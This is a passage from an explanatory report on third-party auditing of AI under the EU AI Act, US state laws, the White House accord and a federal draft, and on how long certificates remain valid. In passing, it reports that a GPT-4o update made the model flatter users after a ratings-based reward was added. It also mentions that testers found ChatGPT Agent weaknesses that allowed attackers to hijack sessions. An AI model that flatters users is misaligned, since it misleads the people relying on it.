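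Outside certifiers, which the Act calls notified bodies, have a role in two areas. A developer of a biometric system, such as one that identifies people by their faces, needs a certifier if it has not fully applied the EU's technical standards. Learned systems that form part of regulated products, such as many medical devices, go through the outside checks that the laws on those products already require.

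This division reflects the history of product regulation more than the opacity of the systems. A system designed to influence how people vote is on the high-risk list, but its developer may assess it without involving a notified body. A fairly simple learned system in a medical scanner may need assessment by a notified body because scanners needed it long before they contained AI.

Some developers may also conclude that their system poses no significant risk even though its use is on the AI Act's list. New York's employers have similar discretion, but the Act requires developers to write down their reasons and denies this exemption to any system that profiles individuals, which would rule out most credit models.

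Authorities can demand the technical records, but the public sees much less. If a system does not comply, the authorities can order the developer to correct or withdraw it, and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. An applicant refused a loan can ask the bank for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. That explanation will probably be more useful to her than the declaration the bank wrote about itself.

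None of these high-risk rules applies yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026 for the listed uses and a year later for products, but the technical standards developers needed were not ready. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and August 2, 2028 for products.

### Outside evaluators for general-purpose models

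The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have applied since August 2025. Developers of the most capable models must evaluate them and reduce any "systemic" risks. The Act does not require an outsider to take part, but the accompanying Code of Practice does. Most leading American developers signed this part of the code, but Meta refused.

A signatory must have qualified independent evaluators examine its model unless the model is at least as safe as one already shown to be safe. A developer is also exempt if it looked for evaluators early, for instance through a public call lasting 20 working days, and could not find any. Because so few experts are available, developers may be able to use this second exemption fairly often. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, has also had to consider who is qualified, and the Commission's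 *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* presents the results of its workshop on evaluators' qualifications and independence.

The code requires every signatory to examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over a model; and harmful manipulation. Harmful manipulation covers attempts to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of powerful decision-makers, which is very close to what Kokuryo and colleagues feared. Unlike the Act's ban on manipulative systems, the code requires signatories to look for the problem before release. Each developer still decides what level of risk is acceptable. It sends its report to the AI Office, and the public may receive a summary.

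### Three American states

The United States has no federal law that requires outside audits of AI developers, so some states have passed their own. According to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026), the governor of Illinois signed a law in July that requires yearly independent audits of the major frontier developers. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* explains that this law, SB 315, also makes each developer publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks and update it every year. The law also sets rules for the auditor's access and for keeping and publishing the results.

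Illinois has gone further than any other state, but its auditors will work largely from a plan that the developer wrote. A developer that promises little will be easier to audit than one that promises a lot. Publishing the plans may partly correct for this, because outsiders can compare competing companies' plans and ask why one is vaguer than another.

California has begun to regulate AI auditors, although its 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, does not require large developers to hire one. The law requires them to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) describe the approach as trusting companies to design their own safeguards while giving public bodies the power to verify what the companies say. They think the state still needs a stronger supply of evaluators. Two laws that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September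 2026 are meant to help. SB 813 calls for a state agency to convene working groups that will set standards for "independent verification organizations". AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors, sets standards for their independence and prohibits anyone not on the register from conducting an AI audit.

In Virginia, HB 797 directs a legislative commission to recommend how the state should license such organisations, and legislators may consider a bill in early 2027.

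It is too soon to say whether it works better to start by creating demand for audits or by registering auditors. Illinois has created demand before anyone has agreed who is competent to do the audits, while California could end up with a register of auditors whom few companies have to hire. The two laws would work well together in a single state.

The Transparency Coalition, which campaigned for such laws, compares the new auditors to the big accounting firms. It notes that a single fraud can destroy an auditor, as happened to Arthur Andersen after it approved the accounts of the energy company Enron. The example is less reassuring than it sounds, because Andersen approved the accounts despite having a great reputation to lose. Congress responded in 2002 by creating a public board to inspect the work of listed companies' auditors, which is much closer to the rechecks in Gujarat than relying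 on reputation is.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's preferred term for AI. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of checking that the two-page document sets out:

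1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment in training and in use, including cyber, biological and chemical dangers.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether they work.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that someone fixes the problems.

The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said the companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." If an auditor finds a serious fault and the board ignores it, the accord offers no remedy other than the embarrassment the company would suffer if the public found out.

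Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord also does not define what qualifications an auditor needs, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. One might hire the firm that helped design its controls, or agree a scope that leaves out the main risks. Desai is right about these omissions, though she has a commercial interest in stricter rules because she runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI audits and has certified Anthropic.

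Evaluators have begun to write standards for themselves. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, appeared eleven days before the accord. It asks that no frontier developer own or govern an evaluator or do other significant business with it, and that evaluators refuse any reward that depends on their findings. It also asks that evaluators have full editorial control and be free to report disagreements with one another and with the company's staff.

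The forum also has a longer standard, AEF-1. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that it is full of loopholes. He imagines an evaluator whose sister runs the company under examination. During the work she offers the evaluator a job at four times his salary, and the evaluator worries that a harsh report would mean no further invitations. According to Bak-Coleman, AEF-1's employment check overlooks pending job offers, recent employment and past consulting. The standard also permits its donors to hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

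A longer list of disclosures would easily close most of these loopholes. The fear of losing future access is harder to address, as Bak-Coleman recognises, because it affects even evaluators with no ties to the company. A standard that evaluators write for themselves cannot oblige a developer to give them access again.

### A federal draft

The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a June discussion draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would have the government license verification organisations to audit frontier developers. The draft defines a frontier developer as a company that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and had more than $50 million in revenue in the previous year.

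Its auditors would check that a developer keeps its promises and also assess whether its plan is adequate to achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the draft defines as enough to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This avoids the weakness of the Illinois approach, but it requires auditors to make a judgement that nobody knows how to make. Suppose a model has a one in 10,000 chance of causing a million deaths, which is an expected loss of 100 lives. An auditor would have to weigh this against the benefits of faster medical research, and both figures would be little more than guesses.

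The federal draft would require developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish their plans, and every frontier developer to publish a report when it releases a new model. Developers could remove trade secrets and security-related material, but would have to justify each redaction and keep the removed text for five years. Under the arrangement between Anthropic and METR, readers learned what kinds of evidence were missing. The draft would also preserve the evidence, so that a later investigator could judge whether the company had a good reason to withhold it.

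A developer that broke these publication and reporting rules could be fined up to $1 million for each day of the violation. The draft also has a section on the "federalization" of state laws about developing AI models, which could displace the audits in Illinois.

### Which harms the audits would miss

CDT warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could overlook the most important sources of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. The table compares six schemes whose terms are fairly clear.

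| Scheme | Who examines | What they examine | Who sees the result | What follows from a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local Law 144 | Auditor hired by the employer or vendor | Selection rates by sex and race | The public, in summary | Nothing under this law |
| Digital Services Act, Article 37 | Auditor hired by the platform | The platform's legal duties, including risks to public debate | The Commission; the public, with redactions | A month to act or explain; possible investigation |
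| EU AI Act, credit models | The developer | Its own compliance | Authorities, on request | Correction or withdrawal; possible fine |
| EU code, general-purpose models | The developer and outside evaluators | Four systemic risks, including manipulation | The AI Office; perhaps a public summary | The developer must reduce the risk |
| White House accord | Auditor or evaluator of the company's choice | Whether safety controls work | A committee of the board | The company is expected to fix the fault |
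| Federal draft | Licensed organisation | Compliance, and whether plans for catastrophic risk are adequate | A federal testing centre | Fines for breaking the publication and reporting rules |

The American measures for frontier AI do worst on CDT's second point. The federal draft counts a risk as catastrophic only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The harm must also come about in one of a few ways, such as help with a weapon, an unsupervised cyberattack or a model's escape from control. This definition would exclude a companion chatbot that made a million people a little lonelier or one that tilted an election. A chatbot could therefore pass this audit without anyone checking whether it manipulates people, though legislators have good reasons to begin with the worst dangers.

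CDT's third point, from *Assessing AI* (2025), is that impartial investigators need freedom to choose what they examine and to describe what they find. No scheme in the table fully provides this. Article 37 comes closest, because the law sets what the audit covers and the Commission receives the whole report. The accord is the weakest, because its outside auditor reports to the company's own board.

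Better rules would not solve the technical problem of measurement. CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) observes that it remains very difficult to build tests that reliably measure what assessors want to know. The EU code includes manipulation on its list, for example, but that does not settle how to measure it.

### How long a certificate lasts

All these examinations describe a system at a particular time, and developers change their systems constantly. Suppose a bank retrains its loan model every month and has it audited once a year. The auditor examines one version in twelve. A fault that appears at a random time would go unexamined for six months on average. If the bank receives 1,000 applications a week, it would decide about 26,000 in that time. With quarterly audits, the average wait would be about six and a half weeks, or 6,500 applications.

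AIUC-1, a private standard for AI agents, requires quarterly testing. Desai reports that a professional body for American accountants now offers it together with the standard examination of a technology company's security controls. The shorter interval is a clear improvement, but it is expensive. Experts who can assess frontier models are scarce, and examining the models four times a year would require about four times as many experts unless software did most of the testing.

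Certificates for ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, usually last three years, and the certifier visits every year. They can last that long because they cover how the organisation manages AI, not how any model behaves. A certifier checks that the company has a policy on AI, has given people responsibility for it, assesses risks and effects on the public, and corrects problems it finds. Anthropic has held such a certificate since January 2025, and Claude has changed a great deal since then. The second bank could have kept one valid throughout its move from 28,000 to 46,000 if its staff followed their procedures.

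Under a 2022 law, the US Food and Drug Administration can approve future changes to a medical device in advance. The maker of a device that uses a learned model can submit a plan for these changes with its application for the device. The plan describes what the maker may change, how it will retrain and test the new version, what results the version must achieve, and what could go wrong. Once the agency has approved the plan, the maker can introduce any change that fits it without a new application. A change outside the plan usually needs fresh approval.

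A regulator could treat the second bank the same way. The plan might allow the threshold to move between 26,000 and 31,000 if the bank first tried the new figure on 500 recent borrowers. A move to 29,000 could then go ahead at once. A move to 46,000 would require a new examination, and somebody would probably notice that the bank had changed borrower D's record.

The EU AI Act takes a similar approach. A certificate from a notified body can last up to four years for a listed use and five for a product, but a substantial change to the system requires a new assessment. A change does not count as substantial if the developer planned it in advance and the first assessment covered it. The table shows how each approach would treat the second bank's new threshold if that approach applied to the bank.

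| Approach | How long a result lasts | After the threshold moved to 46,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly audit | A year | Possibly nothing until the next audit |
| AIUC-1 | Retesting every quarter | The next test might reveal the change |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Usually three years, with yearly visits | Still valid if staff followed procedure |
| EU notified body | Up to four or five years | New assessment if the change was substantial and unplanned |
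| Approved plan for changes | As long as changes fit the plan | New examination before anyone used it |

An approved plan works well when developers can say in advance what might change and how to recognise a bad result, as they can for a threshold or a program that detects tumours. But a new version of a general-purpose chatbot may differ from the old one in thousands of ways that nobody listed. The OpenAI update that made GPT-4o flatter users did well in the company's automated tests, so it would probably have satisfied a plan that relied on them.

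Regulators could still use the idea for chatbots if the plan concerned the training process. A developer might promise to seek a new examination whenever it changed what the training rewards. That promise would have covered the GPT-4o update, which added a reward based on users' ratings.

### Governments as testers

A government can employ its own experts to test models instead of licensing private certifiers. These experts do not depend on the developer's fees, they can handle classified information about weapons, and a developer cannot replace them with someone more lenient.

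Government testers have found faults in AI systems. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation had discovered two previously unknown weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them with another technique could take control of the session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses within one business day. Britain's AI Security Institute had also sent the company more than a dozen reports on its safeguards against biological misuse. These results are impressive, but OpenAI let the testers in voluntarily and decided what to announce.

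Developers have less choice in Europe, where since August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. It can also demand access, which can include source code. Private evaluators such as METR have no legal right to such access. A developer that refuses the Commission access risks a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover.

American testing is voluntary and partly secret. The executive order *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* provides for classified benchmarks for AI models. In September 2026, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies, asked Trump to publish the framework the government uses to review frontier models. Officials have good reason to keep test questions about biological weapons secret, but it is much harder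 to see why the procedure should be secret, since without it the public cannot know what a review involves.

The federal draft would strengthen the American centre and give it $100 million a year for three years. But the government would need a developer's consent to publish information the developer gave the centre, and no federal, state or local authority could use that information to regulate the activity it concerned. These protections would encourage companies to be frank, but they would also leave the centre with evidence of danger that it could not reveal or, in most cases, act on. The centre's powers would expire after three years.

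The centre would also have conflicting tasks, because the draft requires it to measure the risks of AI while helping the United States stay ahead and speeding up the adoption of AI. Congress once gave the Atomic Energy Commission a similar combination of tasks, then split the agency in 1974 because the promoters of nuclear power had regulated it poorly. Developers do not pay government testers, but ministers who want their country's companies to win may still put pressure on the testers.

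Government control of testing can be dangerous. Since August 2023, China has required a security assessment and official registration before a company offers the public a chatbot that could influence public opinion. Under a technical standard published in 2024, developers should test the chatbot with at least 1,000 questions and get acceptable answers to at least 90% of them. Content that violates "core socialist values" counts as unsafe. The scheme is one of the few that check a chatbot's possible effect on public opinion before its release, and one of its purposes is to keep public opinion in line with the government's views.

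A democratic government can reduce this danger by publishing its criteria and letting courts review its decisions. It also needs staff, for whom it competes with developers and private evaluators. Britain has its own institute but also wants a private market in AI assurance. The *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* from DSIT, Britain's technology department, identifies quality, skills and access to information as problems for this market. A government with few experts could let private certifiers examine most systems and have its own staff repeat a random sample of their work, as the engineers did in Gujarat.
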